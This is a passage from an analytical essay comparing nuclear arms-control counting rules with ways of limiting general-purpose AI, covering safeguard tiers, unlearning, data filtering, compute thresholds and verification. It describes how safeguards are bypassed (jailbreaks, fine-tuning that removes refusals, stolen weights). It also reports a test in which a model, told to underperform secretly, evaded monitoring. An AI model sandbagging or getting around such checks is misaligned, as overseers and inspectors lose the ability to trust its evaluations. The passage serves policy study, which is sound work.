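Both explanations predict that the United States would refuse a binding limit on nuclear SLCMs, because the inspections and the restrictions would both have affected ships carrying conventional Tomahawks.

The terms of the declarations suggest that the two governments' interests shaped what they agreed to limit. *Long-range Nuclear Cruise Missiles and Stability*, written after the Soviet Union broke up, lists 337 nuclear Tomahawks and perhaps 100 of the comparable Soviet missile, so the cap of 880 constrained neither side. Two months after the declarations, President Bush withdrew the nuclear missiles from ships, although verification was as difficult as before. That difficulty helps explain why the two governments settled for a promise, but the United States still gave up a weapon it no longer wanted at sea.

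#### The INF ban

The Tomahawk comes close to a natural experiment, since nearly the same missile existed on land and at sea. Nuclear and conventional versions would have been as hard to tell apart on land as at sea, and a ban on both versions would have removed the need to distinguish them in either place.

Coe and Vaynman mention this kind of solution in a footnote. The interwar powers could have banned all mechanized vehicles, civilian as well as military, so that any such vehicle would have been a violation. They would have lost the civilian vehicles, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover. The United States accepted a similar trade-off on land, where it had no conventional cruise missile in service, but refused it at sea, where it planned to have thousands. The ban included conventional missiles for the sake of verification, but it covered only land-based ones because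 the United States wanted to keep its conventional missiles at sea.

Inspecting a destroyer reveals more than inspecting a missile garage, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's explanation. But states are also reluctant to limit a weapon with many uses. High integration therefore supports both explanations, and these cases cannot fully separate them.

#### Conventional ballistic missiles

Counting conventional warheads made inspections easier, but it was not strictly necessary for verification, since inspectors could have checked these warheads with the radiation detectors that the treaty already allowed for ballast. The rule was a compromise with Russia, which had wanted a ban. The United States could accept the rule mainly because it planned so few of these weapons.

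#### Gliders

The exemption of gliders is the hardest case for the verification explanation, because it depended on a warhead that Russia could not inspect. Counting all gliders would have been easier to verify, and Vaddi and Acton later proposed doing so for those launched from land. The exemption makes much more sense as an attempt to protect the American prompt strike projects. Vaynman and Volpe themselves treat hypersonic vehicles as neutral evidence because other factors made arms control unattractive.

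Across the four cases, states' interests are the better guide to which weapons the treaties limited, while what states could verify is the better guide to the form of the limits. The superpowers' interests sometimes overlapped. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that they also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which may be why they kept negotiating when verification was poor.

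### The weakness of each rule

Exempting one version of a weapon leads to arguments about how easily its owner could change it back. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the faster one side can rearm, the better the other side's chance of detecting it must be. Inspectors would have plenty of time to notice if a conversion took two years to undo, but one that took a week to undo might be reversed before their next visit. New START set no minimum time for undoing a conversion, which left the dispute over the B-52H without a clear answer.

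If a treaty counts both the nuclear and conventional versions of a weapon, each conventional one leaves a country near its limit with less room for nuclear ones. This was tolerable for a few dozen conventional Tridents. But if START I had counted each of the 4,000 planned Tomahawks as one warhead, they would have used up two-thirds of the 6,000 warheads the United States was allowed.

**Banning both versions** means giving up the conventional weapon too, and that loss can grow, as it did for Russia when other countries acquired missiles that the INF Treaty barred it from having. A limit of zero also needs closer monitoring than a higher limit, according to Coe and Vaynman, because the first few illegal weapons make a bigger difference when the other side has none. Both countries in the INF Treaty could accept some uncertainty about compliance because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

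A political promise lasts as long as the government that made it wants to keep it. The withdrawal of the nuclear Tomahawks lasted partly because the Navy had little use for them, and it did not stop a later administration from proposing a new nuclear sea-launched cruise missile.

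## Safe and dangerous versions of one AI model

On September 1, 2026, the American company Anthropic released one AI model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use it directly. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company describing them as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards".

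Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on Fable and Mythos, confirms that the two have identical weights. They differ only in the software around the model and in who may use it. This makes them more alike than the nuclear and conventional Tomahawks, which had different warheads, and closer to a single missile that accepts either warhead.

The line between the versions is also less clear than their names suggest. Anthropic's report describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. "More permissive" is more accurate, because Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anthropic relaxes the biological safeguards for vetted life scientists through one program and planned to relax the cybersecurity safeguards through another. Business customers can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly,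 through a product that scans their code for security flaws. The version that is probably the most dangerous is not for sale. Anthropic made this "helpful-only" version for its own tests by removing the safeguards against harmful requests.

### GPT-6 Astra's access tiers

Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which has several levels of access under one name. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

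The default version refuses most advanced security work. Approved defenders can apply for a tier called Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes as access to general-purpose models with safeguards tailored to defensive work. A small group of testers received Astra's full cybersecurity capabilities first. According to Fortune (2026), the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations. OpenAI can also make the model refuse more requests than the default version does for users it considers high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

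OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that how many cybersecurity tasks the model completes depends heavily on the user's access tier. On tasks that asked for a working demonstration of how to exploit a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4 percent by default and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. On tasks that simulate attacks to test a system's defenses, it completed 7.4 percent by default and 76.9 percent with Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue still has limits. On a separate test of arbitrary cybersecurity requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent with that tier. The model has the underlying ability in every case, so these differences reflect what OpenAI permits each user to do.

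### What the models can do without safeguards

Anthropic had released an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for those models says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treated the model as having reached its CB-1 threshold, the point at which a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon.

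Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher CB-2 threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. The company said this judgment was much less clear than it had been for its earlier models.

The strongest sign that the model might be close to CB-2 came from an exercise about defending crops. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each worked with someone skilled in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

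Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every pair had the model, so the exercise could not show how large the advantage would have been without it. A trial on novel chemical agents compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but a comparison group of three is very small.

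When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise in its tests of Mythos 5.1, this time with five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders still could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 modestly more capable than Mythos 5, so the change in ranking probably reflects the small number of teams more than any difference between the models. Individual judgments also varied a lot. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4.

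These exercises ended with written plans, which are much easier to produce than a weapon. However, the experts who tried to plan attacks mostly used an early helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses they found were less severe in the final model. The tests support the general conclusion that the unrestricted models give real help to capable people, but they do not measure precisely how much.

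### Where developers can make the change

Developers can make a safer version of a model at five points, from the settings of the finished product back to its training text. The table shows how a change at each point affects the weights and what it takes to undo that change.

| Where the change lies | Effect on the weights | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | None | The company changes an account's permissions |
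| Filters around the model | None | Someone runs the weights without the filters |
| Refusal training | Changes how the model responds, but leaves most of its knowledge | A modest amount of further training |
| Removal of knowledge after training | Is meant to erase knowledge, but often only suppresses it | Often very little further training |
| Dangerous data left out before training | Most of the knowledge never enters the weights | Much more training on the missing material, or supplying the information when asking a question |

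#### Filters and refusals

Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, programs that screen what passes between the user and the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 sends certain risky requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's apps, the user then gets Opus 4.8's answer and a notice of the switch.

Astra has several kinds of filter. One monitors patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes and pauses the answer if the patterns suggest harmful content. A separate check then determines whether the answer may continue. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse, so a user who gets past one layer still has to get past the others. On a set of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for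 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These measures have held up fairly well against ordinary users. Four outside companies tried to break Astra's safeguards with more information than the public has, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. It expects any model of this type to have some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. Anthropic similarly described breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

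The same measures offer much less protection against someone who has the weights. Access rules and filters exist only on the company's servers, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training is part of the weights, but researchers have repeatedly shown that further training can undo it. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritizing this.

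Most research on safeguards assumes that the developer wants them to work and that the opponent is a user or a thief. In a treaty between states, the opponent may be the developer or the government it answers to. Anthropic and OpenAI can clearly produce models without refusals when they need them, since both already make helpful-only versions for testing. An AI company could give a government's account full access the same day, whereas the US Air Force expected to need years to restore nuclear capability to its converted B-52Hs.

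#### Removing knowledge after training

A more ambitious approach, called "unlearning", alters a trained model's weights so that it does badly on a chosen subject, such as dangerous virology, but keeps its other abilities. If this worked reliably, a developer could train one model, remove the dangerous knowledge from a copy and release the copy.

So far, further training has tended to restore the removed knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that they could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training, where a step is one small update to the weights. Training a large model from scratch takes many thousands of steps. The knowledge had evidently remained in the weights in some form, much as the capped wires remained in the B-52H.

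After unlearning, a model can therefore appear ignorant of a subject when tested but still contain most of the knowledge. Unlearning may still help against users who can only send questions to the model, but it is a weak safeguard for weights that anyone can download.

#### Leaving out dangerous data

The most durable results so far come from filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They trained some on the full collection of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and others on versions without documents related to biological threats.

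The filter first flagged documents that contained keywords from a list, then used a small language model to select which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on knowledge that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The wording of many multiple-choice questions gives away the answer, so the researchers also used a subset without such clues and a version that did not show the model the choices. The filtered models scored near chance on the dangerous topics and did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

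The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as existing defenses added after training had withstood.

That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the text the models originally learned from. The experiment shows that filtering can frustrate someone with a small budget, but not that it would stop a government, which could afford far more training, or a developer that had kept the removed documents. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and even the unfiltered one would have been little use to a weapon maker. The study therefore measured how well filtering suppresses knowledge, and any effect on real danger is an extrapolation.

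Filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt or connected them to a search tool that found it. In this respect, a filtered model is a bit like a conventional missile that could still accept a nuclear warhead from elsewhere. How much this matters depends on whether the user can find the information and recognize its importance. A defense added after training helped with this problem, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, though not against every attack.

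#### Does filtering work at larger sizes?

Filtering may become less effective as models grow. Larger models learn more from each example, so they could learn a lot from a few dangerous documents that the filter misses. They may also be able to work out missing facts from the ordinary science that the filter leaves in.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found the opposite trend, with filtering becoming more effective as models grew. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, which did less damage to the models' other abilities. The largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered one trained with roughly one seven-thousandth of the computing.

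This is encouraging, but the largest model in the study was smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and frontier models are much larger than either. Nobody has shown publicly that the trend continues at that size. Medical text is also fairly easy to recognize. Filtering would probably work less well for cybersecurity, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. A developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would also remove a good deal of material on programming. Anthropic instead lets Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws at every level of access.

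Filtering also has a commercial cost. Anthropic can serve both the public and vetted scientists with one set of weights, whereas a company that filtered its data would have to train a second model for the scientists or do without one. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) explored a way around this. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia so that knowledge of biology collected in a designated part of the weights, then deleted that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. A developer could use this approach to get two versions with different weights from one training run, the closest AI equivalent so far to building two physically different missiles on one production line. However, the model was tiny, and the developer could still keep the complete copy.

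### What an inspector could observe

An inspector could roughly estimate a model's size from the size of its weights file, but nobody can tell from the weights what the model knows or what its owner uses it for. Inspectors could confirm that two files are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the files. This would not distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, since identical weights give the same hash. A trivial change to one weight would also give a harmless model a new hash.

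To distinguish Fable from Mythos, an inspector would have to examine the running service, including which filters are active and which accounts are exempt from them. The findings would be valid only at the moment of inspection. For a model trained on filtered data, the inspector would need to see the training data and reliable records showing that the developer used no other data. Companies guard both closely. The inspector would also have to rule out a second, unfiltered model elsewhere.

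#### Testing for an absent capability

The inspector could instead ask the model to do something dangerous. One success would prove that the model has the capability, but a failure could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it is refusing, or that the inspector asked badly.

A model that refuses to answer a question may still know the answer. OpenAI tested Astra on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, where it treats a score of 80 percent as a warning sign. Astra scored 63.33 percent, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. The true figure lies between the two, so the raw score alone would have been falsely reassuring.

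A capable tester can also miss what another tester finds. The security company Irregular tried Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke into a widely used, hardened browser. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. The targets and conditions were different, so the results do not contradict each other, but a treaty inspector with only Irregular's results might have concluded that hardened systems were safe from Astra. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

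An inspector may also miss a model's dangerous answers by chance. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an inspector who tries 300 times has a 26 percent chance of seeing one, while someone who tries 5,000 times has a chance of more than 99 percent. A person with the weights can keep trying long after an inspector's visit ends.

The owner might also want the model to fail. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, the company's monitoring missed most of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform secretly. Astra was following instructions, so the result is not evidence that it underperforms of its own accord. But a government with something to hide could give a model the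 same instructions before an inspection, and the inspectors would know that model less well than OpenAI knows Astra.

Inspectors could get stronger evidence by training a copy of the model further to see whether a missing capability returns. OpenAI did this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had filtered some dangerous chemical and biological material out of their training data. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) then trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, but it did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level in either field. This kind of test can expose a capability that the developer has only suppressed, but it requires access to the weights, and a negative result applies only to the methods and budget used.

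#### Weights that are already public

The parties to the INF Treaty could cut up a missile in front of inspectors and know that it would never fly again. Deleting a file of model weights gives no such assurance, because other copies may exist. Once a developer has published the weights, people in many countries may have downloaded them, and nobody can collect every copy or confirm that all of them have been deleted.

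Fable, Mythos and Astra run on servers that their developers or business partners control. When someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can add a filter or close an account, as OpenAI did with the weaknesses it found in Astra. A developer can't do this for weights it has given away. If someone finds a better way to draw dangerous abilities out of gpt-oss, OpenAI can publish a safer model, but everyone who has the old one can keep using it.

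## Counting rules for general-purpose AI in an international agreement

Lawmakers have so far decided which AI models to regulate mostly by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number in advance from the number of chips and the length of the training run, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A compute threshold is therefore a counting rule much like those in the strategic treaties, and it applies in the same way whether the finished model goes to a hospital or to a military cyber unit.

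### What current laws count

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold that it considers equally capable. START I used a similar presumption for American and Soviet heavy bombers, counting each one as nuclear until its owner had qualified it for an exempt group.

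California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use a threshold of 10^26. The main duties in both laws apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

None of these laws caps the size or number of models. They also leave out much of the military AI that an arms agreement would be meant to cover. The EU's act does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and an army that trained its own model would have no revenue to count.

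### Compute limits in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than existing laws, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these limits:

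- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s has to be in a declared facility. (The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

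The draft would let people keep running the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A technical body could approve exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP, but the United States and China could each veto any exception. The draft has no general military exemption, although sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors inside.

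*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, of which only four name a threshold, including the institute's draft. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would both ban it above 10^27 and require licenses from 10^25. An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), recommended 10^24. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, and no experiment could settle which is right. Scher and colleagues say they chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model.

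Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical cap. They also cite START I's exchange of data on weapon sites and the INF Treaty's monitoring of missile factories. They write that a precedent shows that a mechanism is politically and practically feasible, but not that it would work for AI. They use the treaties mainly to support caps, declarations and inspections. The next sections also apply the treaties' rules for weapons with nuclear and conventional versions, a step that their argument does not by itself support.

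### Five rules for one model

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Hospitals use it to interpret scans and plan treatment. The military of the company's home country uses the same weights to find and exploit security flaws in foreign networks. An agreement with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could treat this model in at least five ways.

| Rule | What the state declares | What the other side checks | How the state could cheat |
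|---|---|---|---|
| Count every model above the threshold | Each large training run, whatever the model is for | Whether declared chips did the declared work and nothing else | Understate a run, or train at a secret site |
| Ban the class | That it has stopped all such training | Whether any chips are doing a training run that large | Train in secret, or keep improving an older model |
| Exempt a version shown to be safe | The model, its training data and its safeguards | What the model can do, and whether the public service runs the same model | Show inspectors one model and use another, or remove the safeguards later |
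| Count data centers and chips | The location and number of AI chips | Chips on site, compared with the declaration and factory records | Leave older chips out of the declaration |
| Rely on a political declaration | Whatever it has promised to report | Only what its own intelligence agencies can find out | Break the promise quietly |

#### Counting every model

This rule counts the model as one before and after the military starts using it, so inspectors do not need to know what either customer does with it. New START's rule for conventional warheads had the same advantage, which would matter more for AI because a model's use can change from one request to the next.

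But the number of models is a poor measure of how much AI a country can use. A country with 700 missiles and bombers can attack a limited number of targets, while a country with one AI model can run a million copies if it has enough chips. A ceiling on the number of models would encourage developers to train fewer, larger ones, which is probably the opposite of what the parties would want. The rule makes more sense without a ceiling, if it requires steps such as testing before release for each counted model. The hospitals would then lose little, but the military could also keep using the model.

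#### Banning the class

How a ban affects this model depends on when the company trained it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the hospitals and the military could both keep using the model if it existed before the agreement, though nobody could retrain it heavily. If the company had not yet trained it, neither customer would get it. The medical exception would not help much, because a general-purpose model trained for hospitals could probably attack networks as well. The exception is safe only for narrow models, such as one that does nothing but read scans.

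The best argument for a ban on all large models is the one that persuaded American negotiators of the INF Treaty in 1987. If large medical models were legal, a government could keep the data centers, staff and methods it needs to build a dangerous model, and an inspector who found a large training run would have to work out its purpose. Under a ban, any large training run would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

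The best argument against a ban on large models is that it would stop improvements to a technology that hospitals, programmers and schools already use. Under the INF Treaty, the United States gave up only a conventional missile that it might have wanted later.

#### Exempting a safe version

The company could offer the hospitals a version with safeguards and give the military a version without them. Only the military version would count under the agreement. But both versions have the same weights, so the company could turn one into the other by changing an account's permissions.

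A stricter test could follow START I, whose exemption did not cover conventional versions of existing nuclear missiles. An equivalent rule for AI would exempt only models that never had the dangerous ability, for example because the developer left the relevant material out of the training data. The hospitals would need a separate model, and its developer would have a reason to make it verifiably different. It is uncertain whether such a difference would last, because the experiments on filtered training data used small models and made only modest attempts to restore what was missing.

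The main reason to want this rule is that it protects benign uses better than the first two. It is also the hardest for inspectors to apply, because they have to show that an ability is absent when the owner may be trying to hide it.

#### Counting chips and data centers

Chips are the part of AI most like a missile, because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could use these choke points, which cruise missiles lacked, to follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared building.

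Under Scher and colleagues' version, each country would declare all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Companies could keep their data centers, though some owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

Inspectors can count chips to estimate a country's capacity to run AI, but not to learn how it uses that capacity, much as they could count a destroyer's launchers to learn how many Tomahawks it could carry but not how many were nuclear. The same data center can serve hospitals and the military on the same day. A military unit could also run a model on a cluster too small to require declaration. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024 trained with nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, can run on a single server with eight H100s.

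A chip count is therefore much better suited to limiting training, which takes thousands of chips, than to limiting use.

### Which verification methods exist

Whether an agreement counts models, bans them or exempts some, inspectors need to know what the chips in a declared data center are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could provide evidence of compliance on its own if fully developed. The working paper is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews.

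Three of the layers depend on people, and governments could begin using them fairly soon. Whistleblower programs would reward and protect employees who report violations, inspectors could interview staff, and intelligence agencies could gather intelligence as they already do. Nobody knows how well these would work against a government that staffed a secret project with a few loyal people.

The other three are technical:

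- Security features inside the chips could keep a record of what each chip has done. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have introduced or announced some of these features, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable.
- Devices attached to the cables between chips could copy the data that passes through them. Inspectors would then check that the data matched the work the owner had declared.
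- Power meters and similar sensors could estimate how much computing a data center had done in total. Inspectors would compare the estimate with the declared total and rerun samples of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trusted.

Baker and colleagues think a cheater could probably get around all three until engineers have made substantial progress. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten still described methods for monitoring known chips as proposed but unfinished. They expect such monitoring to succeed anyway, because inspectors who could not tell what a data center was doing could have it switched off. That is true in principle, but a government is unlikely to accept such shutdowns for the data centers its economy depends on.

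Confidential Computing, one of the chip features, might ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe describe. The owner supplies the model in encrypted form, the inspector supplies encrypted test questions, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved in advance. The program might report only "pass" or "fail", so the inspector never sees the weights and the owner never sees the questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software organization. The owner cooperated in that pilot, which a treaty inspector could not assume.

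#### Hidden data centers

These methods work only at sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other sources can still find most data centers with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, because such a site draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since one with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. In the one test they rely on for the 10,000 figure, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

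Those results are for owners who were not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing one at the upper end would be difficult. They cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and they expect further tracing would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is enough for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each, though nothing suggests that anyone has gathered them in one place.

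### A fixed threshold when training becomes cheaper

A missile that counted as one in 1991 still counted as one in 2009, but increasingly capable models can be trained below a fixed compute threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year.

Suppose an agreement sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP because models above that level are dangerous. After two years, the same capability takes a ninth as much compute, about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer can reach it without coming near the threshold. A developer who stays just under the threshold can train a model about as capable as one that would have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

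Reducing the compute needed for training also makes smaller hidden sites useful. The last two columns of the table extend Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. They call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, so actual times would probably be longer.

| Years after the agreement | Compute for the same capability | Training time on 1,000 H100s | Training time on 100 H100s |
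|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 4 months | 3 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 weeks | 13 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2 weeks | 4 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4 days | 6 weeks |

At the start, a cheater with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could train a forbidden model in about four months. Two years later, a container with 100 chips would be enough. If the parties lowered the threshold each year to keep pace, they would have to watch for ever smaller sites, and by the second year satellites could not distinguish those sites from other buildings.

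The threefold figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven. Better data can also make a model more capable without more training compute. This is one reason *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

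Scher and colleagues would deal with this by letting the head of the technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it, so either could block an extension, much as either side could block a decision in New START's commission. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but without them the limits would lose most of their effect within a few years.

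Baker and colleagues instead think that no agreement can hold back a fixed level of computing or capability indefinitely, so verification should cover the newest and largest models and give governments time to prepare defenses before others can build equivalent ones. This seems more realistic. It also means that a threshold for AI cannot hold for as long as the treaty lasts, as the limit of 700 missiles and bombers did.

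### The political declarations of 2026

Governments have so far relied on promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and executives of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, on September 29, 2026. The accord is between the US government and American companies, so it binds no other country.

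The AI Responsibility Accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would then assess the same controls, and an independent board committee would oversee everything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or agreed testing method. The companies also promised to prevent models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. A military that deliberately used the model in the example to attack a foreign network would not obviously be breaking that promise.

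The companies met administration officials on December 3, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by that January date. Two months after the signing, the accord had not yet produced the required audits.

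The United States and China have moved more slowly. They agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced that they would hold the next round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

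In a November speech, Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He said the two governments were still establishing the incident channel, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state news report). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other.

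This is less than the United States and the Soviet Union promised about sea-launched cruise missiles in 1991, when they agreed to forecast their deployments each year and to cap them. The AI dialogue has no comparable figure for models, chips or training runs. If the company in the example were Chinese, the United States would have no right to know that the model existed.

The argument for starting with promises is that nothing stronger is available. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. An incident channel could also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if neither side accepts any limits. The argument against is that political promises have worked best when they required little sacrifice, as with the nuclear Tomahawks, and neither government thinks it can easily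 give up advanced AI.

### Objections to the comparison

#### Copies are nearly free

A country has to build each additional missile, but anyone with a model's weights can copy the file. Counting copies would be hopeless, so the proposals count training runs and chips. That works for a model on a company's own servers unless someone steals the weights. In their draft, Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and try only to prevent large improvements to those models, which is closer to a freeze than a ban.

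#### People choose the use when they run the model

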